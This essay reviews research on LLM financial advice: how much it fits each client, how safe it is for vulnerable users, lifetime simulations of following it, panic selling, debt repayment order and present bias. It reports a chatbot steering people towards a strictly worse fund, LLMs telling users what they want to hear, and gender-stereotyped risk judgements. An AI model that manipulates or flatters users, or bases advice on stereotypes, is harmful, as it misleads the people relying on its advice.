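Learning what a client wants is useful only if the advice changes to fit. Someone may tell an LLM about a house deposit, a secure job and a dislike of losses, and receive a plan that mentions all three, although only the dislike of losses affected the numbers. Researchers can detect this by comparing the plans an LLM gives many different clients. They have also checked whether the same answer is safe for different people, and simulated the outcomes for people who followed an LLM's advice all their lives.

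### Which facts change the recommendation

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models to recommend how each should divide their money among 20 products, such as savings accounts, bonds, stock funds and cryptocurrency. The profiles included age, income, savings, debts, dependents, risk tolerance, investment experience and time horizon. Ross and Lo kept these characteristics almost uncorrelated, whereas in real life they tend to go together. Older people, for example, often have more savings. Keeping them almost uncorrelated makes it easier to tell which ones affected the recommended portfolio.

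They then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicts an LLM's recommendations from the facts in the profile. This gives each fact j a share sⱼ of the predictive weight, and the shares add up to 1. Ross and Lo measure concentration by adding up the squares of the shares:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k².

If ten facts mattered equally, each would have a share of 0.1 and the concentration would be 0.1. If one fact had 88% of the weight and nine others split the rest equally, the concentration would be 0.78. If only one fact mattered, it would be 1. Ross and Lo call a high concentration "heuristic collapse", meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts depends mainly on one or two.

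The table shows how much of the predictive weight risk tolerance carried, with and without web search.

| Model | Stocks, no search | Stocks, with search | Bonds, no search | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

Ross and Lo summarise the range as 57% to 88% for most models, although their detailed stock results put two of the newer models slightly lower. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, relied most on risk tolerance. Even its cash allocation depended mainly on risk tolerance (82%), whereas GPT-5.4's depended most on how much ready money the client already had (30%). Income made little difference in most of the models.

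Ross and Lo argue that a client's portfolio should not depend almost entirely on one fact, though they do not say which portfolio is right for each client. Under the mean-variance rule, once the forecasts are fixed, the share in stocks depends only on γ. They mention a 2025 study in which Fieberg and colleagues tested 32 LLMs on 64 investor profiles, found the same reliance on risk tolerance, and considered it broadly appropriate in light of portfolio theory.

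Under the rule, £400,000 of secure future earnings raised the best share in stocks from 31% to 100% for the client with £40,000 and a γ of 4 who cannot borrow. Lowering γ to 1 would raise it by the same amount. In this example, wages deserve about as much weight as risk aversion, so GPT-4o's 88% looks far too high. It is harder to say whether GPT-5.4's 55% is too high. These percentages also depend on which clients the researchers invent, since income would carry no weight if everyone earned the same.

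Low concentration does not guarantee a good fit either, because a model can respond to a fact about someone in the wrong way. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) asked two small open models to judge the risk attitudes of 400 invented people. One, Llama, classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Women are more cautious than men on average, but a gap this large is closer to a stereotype than an estimate. When the models played each person and chose between gambles and guaranteed sums, the differences between men and women almost vanished.

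Ross and Lo also measured how similar the portfolios were. Their figures imply that any two clients of GPT-4o had about 41% of their money in the same products, compared with 50% to 55% for the newer models. Although the newer models took more facts into account, their portfolios varied less from person to person than GPT-4o's, which varied mostly in response to a single answer.

Web search had mixed effects. The models almost never searched when they were only allowed or encouraged to, so the researchers made searching compulsory. All four models then spread the money more widely. GPT-4o's portfolios went from the equivalent of about five equal holdings to nearly eight. But the overlap between clients' portfolios rose to about 60% for the newer models, perhaps because the searches led to the same popular products. Concentration fell sharply for GPT-4o's cash recommendations. Ross and Lo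 report that concentration rose by 16% for GPT-4o's stock recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in risk tolerance's share from 88% to 81%.

Clients could not see any of this in their own plans, since each plan may look sensible and come with an explanation that mentions their circumstances. The study covers only one company's models, and newer ones have since replaced them. Still, the more recent models that Bakshi and colleagues tested also changed their advice a great deal when the same household gave a different answer about risk.

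### How much human advisers tailor their advice

Human advisers have the opposite weakness. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) found that Canadian advisers put clients into similar portfolios regardless of the clients' risk preferences and stage of life. An adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of the client's, even after the researchers accounted for the client's characteristics. The average client paid more than 2.7% a year in fees, or over £1,080 on £40,000, which cancelled out the extra return from taking more risk.

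The later journal version covered more than 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients, according to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017). The data came from four large financial firms and ran from 1999 to 2012. Chicago Booth's *Are You Responsible for Your 'Passive' Investments?* reports that clients' characteristics and advisers' preferences together explained only 31% of the differences in how much clients held in stocks.

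These are records of what clients owned, so they partly reflect clients who ignored their adviser or had reasons the data do not show. Experiments avoid this problem by giving different advisers the same fictional client. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) did this with professionals and lay people. Both groups adjusted their advice to the client broadly as portfolio theory recommends, and professionals tended to adjust more. But the advisers' own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their advice.

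Rumpf and colleagues later added LLMs to the comparison in *From Humans to Algorithms* (2026). According to the summary in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), LLMs were far more sensitive to clients' risk preferences than people were, but their recommendations also varied a lot at random.

Some of the human advisers' restraint could be sensible, because a single answer about risk is unreliable. That unreliability is a reason to rely more on the client's age, wages and savings, but the Canadian advisers seem to have relied on their own tastes instead.

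### The same answer for different people

An LLM cannot adapt its advice to facts it does not have, and people often leave out important ones. Suppose someone with $15,000 of credit card debt asks how to start investing $300 a month, without mentioning the debt. An LLM might reasonably suggest a stock fund, which would be fine for someone with no debts. But if the card charges 22% interest and the fund returns 7%, every $3,600 put into the fund instead of paying off the card costs this person about $540 a year.

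Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much difference a user's circumstances make. They prepared general questions about finance and health, inspired by Reddit posts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them without knowing anything about the user. People with professional experience in finance or health care then wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, heavy debts, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to for help.

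Another LLM, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated every answer twice, once without a user profile and once with a particular user's profile. The table gives the approximate scores.

| User's vulnerability | Without the profile | With the profile, finance | With the profile, health |
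|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. All three models showed the same pattern. A developer who tested answers without considering the user would therefore miss most of the danger to the people a mistake would harm most.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether advice improves when users say more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts to each question, chosen either by how relevant professionals considered them or by how likely ordinary users said they would be to mention them. The extra facts raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. The choice of method made no significant difference, because both methods produced similar lists of facts. In finance, the lists shared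 on average 3.75 of their top five facts.

The remaining gap has at least two possible explanations. The rater saw a profile with 14 facts, while the advising model saw at most five, so the model may have lacked information. Or it may have had the right facts and used them badly, as Ross and Lo's results would suggest. An experiment that gave the model the whole profile could distinguish between these explanations. In practice, an LLM might also ask questions or remember earlier conversations, but Kempermann and colleagues tested only single replies.

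The other main weakness is that nobody compared o3's ratings with human experts' ratings. An LLM might mark down almost any advice once it is told that the user is poor and ill. Some scores for low-vulnerability users went up, so o3 did not simply penalise every profile, but this does not show that two points is the right penalty for the others. The results are good evidence that safety depends on the user, but weaker evidence of how unsafe the answers are.

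### A lifetime of following the advice

Choukhmane and colleagues studied what would happen to people who followed an LLM's advice. They had 1,000 American adults write requests for financial advice, and kept 952 of them. Each person described their situation, then asked how much to spend and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included any dollar amounts. In a typical request, according to Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, a person might ask where to invest $50 now and $25 a month after that.

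The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22, with wages, job losses and investment returns that resembled American data. For each simulated year, they gave each person a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and updated the figures in it. GPT-5.2 replied in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. Those amounts, together with that year's luck, determined the person's finances the next year.

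In one example, a 26-year-old earns $62,223 after tax and has $24,380 saved. They write that they struggle to justify spending and would like to go out more. GPT-5.2 recommends keeping three to six months' essential expenses in cash, investing 15% to 25% of pay, and setting up an account only for fun. The smaller model translates this into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, of which $12,445 goes into diversified stock funds.

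On average, the advice was good by the standards of life-cycle theory. About a third of the people surveyed owned no stocks, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that around 40% had less than $10,000 in savings. Nearly everyone in the simulation invested in stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30. The average share in stocks was about 65% and declined after about age 45.

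The advice also addressed the need for ready money, which Harford's objective did not include. Only 6% of people mentioned this need, but 84% of the replies did, usually by recommending an emergency fund. The advice also adjusted sensibly to people's requests, with the recommended saving rate falling by about 10 percentage points when they mentioned financial hardship.

Comparing simulated lives with real ones overstates the effect of the advice. The simulated people follow it perfectly from the start of their careers, while many of the real people are already middle-aged and have little saved. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore also applied each reply once to the person who wrote the request. The share of people who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average share of savings in stocks rose by about 5 points. Their standard is also open to dispute. In Anarkulova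 and colleagues' model, for example, moving out of stocks from the age of 45 would make most people worse off.

### Where the advice stops fitting

The advice was less successful when people's circumstances changed. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and their spending under GPT-5.2's advice fell by a similar proportion. In the life-cycle model, spending hardly falls, because people draw on their savings.

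Suppose someone takes home £30,000 a year, spends £24,000 and has £40,000 saved. If their income drops to £15,000 for a year, they can keep spending £24,000 by withdrawing £9,000, which leaves them with £31,000. If they instead halve their spending to £12,000, they will save £3,000 while out of work. Real households also tend to cut back sharply after losing a job, but they may have no choice. The simulated people had built up emergency funds for this purpose, but the advice they received left the money largely untouched.

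Retired people also received very cautious advice. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, whereas almost everyone in the life-cycle model withdrew more. The researchers calculated that the advice would be optimal only for people who valued next year's spending 3.4% more than this year's. At that rate, spending in 30 years would count 2.7 times as much as spending today. People who want to leave money to their children might save this much, but the requests seldom mentioned bequests. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may recommend saving too much because people tend to fall short of their targets. That could help someone who saves half of what they should, but a person who followed the advice exactly would go without things they could afford.

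GPT-5.2 also tended to leave people's existing investments alone and advise them on where to put new savings. If a client puts £24,700 of their £40,000 into stocks and stocks rise by 50%, the stock share goes from 62% to 71%, assuming the rest earns nothing. The client is now taking more risk, although their attitude and needs haven't changed. Real investors also neglect to rebalance, but GPT-5.2's recommendations had about twice as much inertia.

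Adding the person's finances to the original request barely changed the advice after a job loss. A more structured request, written by the researchers, also included assumptions about returns and taxes and an instruction to act as a professional adviser trained in portfolio theory and life-cycle planning. With this request, spending fell less after a job loss, and retired people used more of their savings. GPT-5.2 could evidently give better advice when the request stated more clearly what the plan was for, but the structured request did not fix the failure to rebalance.

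The advice also varied for reasons unrelated to the client. When the researchers submitted the same request five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, or £2,600 for a client with £40,000. Most of this variation came from the advice itself rather than from converting it into numbers.

Choukhmane and colleagues also simulated requests from different groups separately. Women's requests led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than men's, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended a smaller share in stocks. To find out why, the researchers took requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The label "woman" lowered the recommended share in diversified stocks by 0.54 percentage points in a given year. The content of women's requests lowered it by a further 0.96 points.

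Some of that difference may be appropriate. Women were more likely to ask about debt and safe investments, and someone who prefers safety may be better off with less wealth and less risk. Choukhmane told Vereckey that the effect of the label could reflect reasonable inferences about life expectancy and income, or biases from the training data. In either case, Choukhmane thinks an LLM should ideally tell users about any such inference, so that a woman can correct it if it doesn't apply to her.

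The simulations leave out housing, insurance and debt management, where much unsuitable advice could do harm. Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results, so the main findings do not depend on one model.

### Caution and suitability

A study by Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy seems to reach a less favourable conclusion. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes how 190 professional advisers and nine LLMs each chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the LLMs recommended less risk than the professionals. Under the most cautious LLM version's recommendation, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation.

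These figures correspond to growth of about 3.2% and 4.3% a year. After an adviser's typical fee of 1% a year, the human recommendation would produce about £190,300, almost the same as the most cautious LLM's recommendation would without a fee.

The two studies are compatible because they compare LLMs' advice with different things. Choukhmane and colleagues compared it with what ordinary Americans do, and many of them own no stocks. The King's study compared it with what private bankers recommend to rich clients. An LLM can therefore recommend more risk than most savers take but less than most bankers recommend. Some newer models, however, recommended more risk than the bankers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the bankers' overall pattern.

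The professionals' average is a questionable standard, though. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier draft that covered only two LLMs, found that advisers who held more stocks themselves also tended to hold more for their real clients. They were also more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. Gemini did much the same when the researchers included the adviser's personal details in the prompt, and stopped when they removed them. The advisers had also answered in late 2019 and early 2020, when the investment outlook was different.

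The claim that caution brings little benefit depends on how one measures risk. According to the draft, moving down one step on the scale of seven portfolios lowers the expected return by an estimated 1.07 percentage points a year over ten years, but changes volatility by only about 0.35 points. If volatility fell from 10% to 9.65%, the safer portfolio would score higher under the mean-variance formula only for clients with a γ above 31, who would be far more cautious than almost anyone. But these estimates cover ten years, so they are of little use for a client who needs £35,000 for a house deposit within a year, for whom caution is the right advice.

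The stronger criticism is that most of the LLMs responded less than the professionals to differences between clients. This is probably compatible with the finding that LLMs are too sensitive to risk preferences, because the advisers had to infer the fictional clients' attitudes to risk from details such as age, wealth, experience and lifestyle. LLMs may rely heavily on a stated attitude to risk, but give cautious, middling advice when they have to infer one. If so, a client who never mentions risk could receive generic advice that suits few people well.

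### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Poorly fitted advice would do less harm if people recognised and ignored it. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested this by having 64 participants discuss investments with a small LLM, Llama-3.1 8B. The model identified investors' preferences with an accuracy of 0.70, against 0.85 for a human expert, which is about twice the error rate. It matched or nearly matched the expert in most cases, but had trouble when an investor's wishes conflicted.

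In one small study, personalised advice from an LLM improved people's decisions only when the LLM had understood their preferences correctly. When it had misunderstood them, it could steer people towards unsuitable investments. Participants did not seem to notice when the advice was worse, and they preferred an extroverted version of the adviser to another version that gave better advice. Much better models now exist, so the study's accuracy figures are out of date, but a better model would not necessarily make people better judges of advice.

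A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two fictional index funds, one of which was strictly better, so the other could not suit anyone. A chatbot increased the share of people who chose the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and reduced it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but less. The experiment had 3,700 participants, according to University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

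People do not believe everything an LLM tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, mentions an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. It also mentions evidence that LLMs giving personal advice are more inclined than people to say what the user wants to hear. Users are therefore most likely to accept bad advice when it is well explained or flatters them.

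*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute of what happens after people receive an LLM's advice. Most of the 2,302 participants, all in Britain, spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Even for the most serious problems, the figure was 62%.

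The trial tested personalisation directly by giving GPT-4o, an older model, some users' personal details and questionnaire answers. This raised the share who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and these users later reported higher well-being than those who received advice without personalisation. People may have been generous in what they counted as following advice, since 59.5% of the control group also said they had done so after a chat about hobbies. Overall, the people who received advice were no better off after two to three weeks than the control group. The trial did not cover advice about money.

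## Plans that people cannot carry out

In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations, people followed GPT-5.2's advice exactly for their whole lives. Real people miss payments, spend their reserves and sell investments at bad moments. A plan that is best if followed exactly may therefore be poor for the person who receives it.

Suppose a client has £40,000 and can either put it all in stocks or put 60% in stocks and keep the rest in cash. Stocks fall by half and then rise by 150%, which leaves them 25% above their starting value.

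| Plan | Value after the fall | Final value if the client holds on | Final value if the client sells after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stocks | £20,000 | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| 60% stocks | £28,000 | £46,000 | £28,000 |

A client who never sells ends up with £4,000 more under the all-stock plan. But some clients would hold on after losing 30% of their money and sell after losing half. They would end up with £20,000 under the all-stock plan and £46,000 under the other plan. If the adviser does not know whether a client would sell after losing half, the all-stock plan has the higher average result in this scenario only when the chance that the client holds on is above 87%.

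Let V(a) be the value of following plan a exactly, and let b(a) be what the person actually does after receiving plan a. An ordinary optimiser maximises V(a), while a planner who allows for behaviour maximises V(b(a)). The second task is harder because the planner must forecast the person's behaviour as well as the market.

### What popular finance books recommend

Popular finance books often attempt such a forecast. *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors* (Choi, 2022) compared economic theory with the advice in the 50 most popular personal finance books on Goodreads.

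One disagreement is about saving. Under the standard theory, people should keep their spending steady and let their saving vary, because an extra pound is worth most when they have little to spend. Earnings usually peak in middle age, so young people should save little or even borrow. But 21 of the books recommend saving the same share of income at every age, usually 10% to 15%.

Suppose someone takes home £20,000 a year for ten years and £40,000 a year for the next ten. If they always save 10%, they spend £18,000 a year at first and £36,000 later. Ignoring interest, they could instead spend £27,000 every year and finish with the same savings. But they would have to borrow £7,000 a year for the first ten years and then immediately start putting aside £13,000 a year. David Chilton, one of the popular authors, doubts that most people can make such a switch. The expected pay rise may also never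 come, and versions of the theory that allow for uncertain pay recommend a small reserve instead of debt.

Other arguments for steady saving are weaker. Thirty-one books praise compound interest, but economic theory already accounts for it and can still imply saving nothing when young. Only four books tell readers to consider Social Security when choosing a savings rate, although it replaced 64% of final earnings for the typical new recipient in their mid-sixties in 2005. Tony Robbins tells readers to keep saving even if their income falls to very little, which resembles GPT-5.2's advice to people who had lost their jobs.

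Seventeen books recommend dividing savings into separate pots, such as one for emergencies and one for a house. Choi notes that this may motivate people to save and that it helps them prepare for large expenses that simple models leave out, although in standard theory it is pointless because a pound is worth the same in any pot. The client who needed £35,000 for a house deposit would have been safe with a separate pot for it, without calculating a limit on stocks.

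Twenty-eight books say everyone should build up a cash reserve, and recommend amounts from $1,000 to two years' income. About a fifth of American households have almost no ready money despite owning a home or a pension. One explanation is that these assets earn enough to make up for the inconvenience. Another, from Angeletos and colleagues, is that people put money out of reach to stop themselves from spending it. Harford's 90-day account would have helped prevent such spending, but it also kept the money from the person who had a tax bill to pay.

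Fourteen books recommend keeping cash savings while owing money on credit cards. In May 2022, American cards charged an average of 16.65% on unpaid balances and savings accounts paid 0.06%, so a $1,000 reserve cost about $166 a year. The most common justification is that the reserve prevents further borrowing. The radio host Dave Ramsey used to tell people to put everything towards their debts, but found that an emergency would make them abandon the plan.

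The books also depart from theory on annuities, which exchange savings for a guaranteed income for life. In a classic model from 1965, people do best by putting all their retirement savings into annuities, because this removes the risk of outliving the money. Only four of the books recommend annuities, and those four mention drawbacks such as dying early, losing control of the money and having no protection against inflation. Dying early matters financially only to people who want to leave money to others, but the other two drawbacks could harm anyone who faces a large bill or rising prices.

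Some popular advice is mistaken. Several authors treat dividends as a reason to prefer a share, although a company that pays out cash is worth that much less afterwards. Eight books prefer fixed-rate mortgages, but most of the discussion overlooks that fixed payments become more of a burden when inflation is lower than expected. In a later summary, Choi judges that economists are generally right where they disagree with popular authors about investments, but is less sure about saving and debt, because the economic models assume perfect self-control.

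### Present bias

Economists often model limited self-control as present bias, an extra preference for whatever is available immediately. In the beta-delta model, a person values a course of action at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

where u₀ is the enjoyment it brings now and u₁, u₂ and so on are the enjoyment it brings in later periods. The number δ, usually just below 1, represents ordinary impatience and reduces the value of each further period by the same proportion. The number β reduces the value of everything that is not immediate. If β is 1, the person has no present bias, and merely getting closer to a decision does not change their mind about it.

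Suppose that saving £200 next month would cost someone 10 units of enjoyment then and bring 12 units later. For simplicity, let δ = 1 and β = 0.7. Today both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so saving is worth

0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4,

and the person sincerely plans to do it. When next month arrives, the cost is immediate and saving is worth

0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6,

so the person spends the money and plans to start the month after. They will keep postponing in the same way unless something changes. Only someone with a β above 0.83 would carry out the plan.

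A person may sincerely intend to save but spend the money when the time comes. An adviser who asked about their intentions in advance would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about what they want from one who watched their spending. Philosophers dispute whether the earlier judgement is the one to respect. If it is, a plan that requires a new decision to save every month is unsuitable for this person.

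### Which debt to repay first

The order of debt repayment is the clearest case in which popular authors accept a higher cost to keep people motivated. Economists recommend paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first. Ten of the books in Choi's survey agree, but nine endorse some version of the "debt snowball", which means paying off debts in order from the smallest balance to the largest. Ramsey, its best-known advocate, argues that people need quick wins or they will get discouraged.

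Suppose someone owes £500 on a card that charges 1% a month and £4,500 on one that charges 2% a month. They can pay £250 a month in total, and they pay only the interest on one card until they have cleared the other. The table compares the two orders in which they could clear the cards. In its last row, people who give up after six months are assumed to pay only the interest from then on.

| | Dearest debt first | Smallest debt first |
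|---|---|---|
| First card cleared | Month 24 | Month 4 |
| Both cards cleared | Month 26 | Month 26 |
| Total interest if they finish | £1,288 | £1,432 |
| Interest over five years if they give up | £4,596 | £4,908 |

Paying the smallest debt first costs £144 more than paying the higher-interest debt first, but clears a card 20 months sooner. It is also worse for people who give up on the plan, because they have used their money to clear the lower-interest debt and still owe more on the higher-interest one.

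To compare the plans fairly, we need to know how many people finish. J-PAL's *The Impact of Reframing Large Debt Burdens into Smaller Goals* gives a figure of about one-third for the clients of an American provider of debt management plans, which negotiates with a borrower's creditors and sets up a single repayment plan. If a third of people would finish by paying the dearest debt first, their average interest cost is

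(1/3 × 1,288) + (2/3 × 4,596) = £3,493.

If a share p would finish by paying the smallest first, the average cost is 1,432p + 4,908(1 − p). This falls below £3,493 once p exceeds 41%. Paying the smallest first is therefore the better plan if it raises the completion rate by more than about seven percentage points.

The required increase depends on the debts. If the larger card charged 3% a month, paying the smallest balance first would cost £404 more, and 44% of people would have to finish. If the balances were £1,000 and £4,000 at the original rates, it would cost £247 more, and 47% would have to finish.

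Account data seem to favour the snowball. *Can Fighting Small Battles Help Win the War?* (Gal and McShane, 2012) studied almost 6,000 clients of a debt settlement company. Kukiewicz (2012) reported in *Want to beat debt?* that people who quickly paid off several balances were more likely to get out of debt, regardless of how much they owed. But these people chose their own approach, and the more determined ones may have been more likely both to close accounts and to get out of debt.

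*Small Victories* (Brown and Lahey, 2014) avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment. Participants had 30 minutes to retype 150 strings of ten characters, arranged in five columns. They worked faster when the columns went from shortest to longest than when the order was reversed or the columns were equal in length. This suggests that early successes motivate people, at least in a short typing task. But when participants could choose an order, they chose shortest to longest least often. Those who chose it benefited more if they had more self-control, so the method may help least the people who most need it. Brown and Lahey conclude that it is worth using for debts only when the interest rates are similar.

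The Social Policy Institute's *Strategies for Debt Reduction* describes a field experiment that compared the two orders more directly. Researchers randomly showed different tips to low-income Americans who had just filed their tax returns. Six months later, people who had seen a tip to pay their smallest debts first were 6 percentage points less likely to have unsecured debt, such as credit card debt, than people who had seen no tip. A tip to pay the most expensive debt first had the same effect.

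With no difference between the tips, the cheaper repayment order is better. The evidence is limited, though, because both effects were only marginally significant according to the study's text, and having no unsecured debt after six months is not the same as completing a two-year plan. Paying the smallest debt first may still be worth trying for someone who has given up before and whose cards charge similar rates, but little evidence supports recommending it to everyone.

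### Selling after a fall

Investors who sell after a crash abandon their plan when it looks worst. In *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021) examined the accounts of 298,556 American households at a large broker from 2003 to 2015. They counted a panic sale when the value of a household's risky investments fell by at least 90% within a month and net sales equalled at least half of the starting value. About 9% of households made at least one panic sale. About one household in a thousand made one in a typical month, compared with about three in a thousand in October 2008.

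In 31% of the panic sales, the household had not returned to risky investments by the end of 2015. Some of these sales were recent, so the share who never return is probably lower. The definition of a panic sale includes people who sold because they needed the money and excludes those who sold only part of their investments.

Whether selling helped or hurt investors depended heavily on when they returned to the market. Someone who sold at the start of the financial crisis and stayed out for 15 months avoided losing another 17%. Those who stayed out for more than about 34 months missed so much of the recovery that they would have done better not to sell. People who sold after the crisis usually lost a lot by doing so.

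The crash of 2020 followed a similar pattern over a few months. American stocks fell 34% and then rose 36% by the end of May. *Cash panickers* (2020), a study by the fund company Vanguard, found that fewer than 0.5% of its investors moved entirely into cash and stayed there. More than half of those who did were better off at the end of March than if they had done nothing, but about 85% were worse off by the end of May.

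More recent evidence also suggests that panic is uncommon. American stocks fell about 9% between late January and the end of March 2026, and recovered by mid-April. Vanguard (2026) reports that only 14% of its investors traded during the first weeks of the Iran conflict, and that buyers outnumbered sellers by nearly four to one. This ratio is based on the number of investors rather than the amount they traded. The typical seller was 56 and the typical buyer 40, so the sellers may have had more to sell. Vanguard's customers may also be unusually patient. S&P Global (2025) describes small investors selling quickly as stocks fell in April 2025 and buying again after prices had rebounded.

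Estimates of the overall cost of bad timing differ by a factor of twelve. In *Mind the Gap 2026*, a report for the research firm Morningstar, Ptak (2026) calculated that American funds returned 9.9% a year over the ten years to 2025, but that the average dollar invested in them earned only 8.7%. On £40,000, the gap of 1.2 percentage points would be £480 a year. Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) analysed the sample from the previous year's Morningstar report, which had found the same gap. In *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds’ Returns*, they put the cost of poor timing at only 0.10% a year, or £40.

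The difference arises because a gap can appear even when an investor makes no mistake. Suppose a fund gains 20% in one year and nothing in the next, an average of 9.5% a year. Someone who invests £1,000 at the start and another £1,000 from their wages a year later ends up with £2,200, a return of 6.5% a year. The gap is three percentage points, even though they invested each sum as soon as they had it. Ptak also warns against treating the gap as proof of bad behaviour. The lower estimate is therefore the better guide to the average cost of bad timing. *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* (Riley, 2026) points out, however, that some individuals may still lose a lot.

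An adviser should therefore not assume that a client will panic. If 9% of households panic over 13 years, the average client just passes the 87% test in the example above. But those households had chosen their own investments, and some would probably have reacted worse to a riskier plan. Clients' opinions of themselves are a poor guide to whether they will panic. People who rated their investment knowledge as excellent were about twice as common among households that sold during the worst months as among all investors.

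### Helping people follow the better plan

An economist could object that advisers should help people carry out the better plan instead of giving them a worse one. Lowering the target leaves everyone who would have met the original one with less money.

Encouragement alone has not worked well. *The effect of encouraging messaging on duration and retention* (Center for Advanced Hindsight) reports that supportive messages did not keep people in a debt management plan. In *Do Prize-Linked Incentives Promote Positive Financial Behavior?*, Burke (2019) randomly offered some of 6,907 borrowers the chance to win prizes for repaying. Those who took part paid off more debt, but the offer had no effect on average, probably because it attracted people who would have repaid anyway.

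More substantial help has had better results. Dobbie and Song (2015) studied an experiment with 80,000 borrowers in difficulty, in which lenders offered a randomly chosen group lower interest rates and more time to repay. Lower rates made people more likely to repay and less likely to go bankrupt, but longer repayment periods had little effect, so extending a plan may not be enough to make people finish it. J-PAL reports on a smaller trial in Tulsa that offered people a faster repayment schedule, reminders and support from friends or relatives. Of those offered this help, 41% used it to plan quicker repayment, and there were signs that credit card debt fell.

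Automatic saving is the economist's best example. Sixteen of the books in Choi's survey tell readers to "pay yourself first", and many of the modern ones recommend an automatic transfer on payday. In the beta-delta example, the person would gain 1.6 units by cancelling the transfer when the month arrived. If cancelling took effort equal to 2 units, they would save as planned.

American workplace pensions already work much like this, with contributions taken straight from pay. According to BenefitsPRO's *Discipline holds as 401(k) savers navigate April's market rebound* (2026), savers put 71% of new contributions into stocks both in March 2026, when the market fell, and in April, when it recovered. Close to half of all contributions went into target-date funds, which adjust the mix of investments automatically. Vanguard (2025) found that 1% of savers who held only a target-date fund traded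 in 2024, compared with 11% of other savers without an adviser.

Patient people may be more likely to hold target-date funds, just as keen borrowers were more likely to enter Burke's prize scheme. But savers as a whole traded much less than they had 15 years earlier, and Vanguard attributes this mainly to the spread of target-date funds. Sorting patient people into one kind of fund would not have reduced total trading, so the automatic design probably helps people keep their investments.

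The objection is therefore strongest for regular saving and investing, where a person can set up the better plan once and then leave it alone. The automated plan need not be cautious. In Anarkulova and colleagues' simulations, the worst losses before retirement were almost as large in a target-date fund as in the optimal all-stock portfolio, so savers who could keep holding the fund through such losses might well keep holding the stocks too.

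Automation is less useful when the right action changes from month to month, and it can keep people in a plan that is wrong for them. Suppose someone without present bias gives up 10 units of enjoyment to save and gets only 9 in return, perhaps because they owe money on a high-interest credit card. Cancelling the automatic transfer would gain them 1 unit but take 2 units of effort, so they keep saving while their card debt accrues interest.

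## What people want and what is good for them

A person can follow a plan perfectly and still do badly because the plan has the wrong aim. For example, a 40-year-old with a secure job and no large payments coming up has saved £40,000 for retirement at 65 and insists on keeping all of it in cash. This plan is easy to carry out, but most advisers would call it a mistake.

Suppose cash just keeps pace with inflation, and stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than cash with a volatility of 18%, as in the earlier examples. In today's money, the cash would still be worth £40,000 after 25 years. A portfolio kept at 62% in stocks, the optimum for a risk aversion (γ) of 2, would have a median value of about £63,500, but about a one-in-five chance of ending below £40,000.

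The mean-variance rule can never recommend what the saver wants. With these forecasts, it sets the best stock share at 123% divided by γ, which is still 12% at a γ of 10 and 1.2% at a γ of 100. Either the saver is making a mistake or the formula leaves out something the saver cares about. To tell which, the adviser needs to know what makes a life go well for the person living it, because a perfectly faithful objective would have to represent that.

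### Four accounts of welfare

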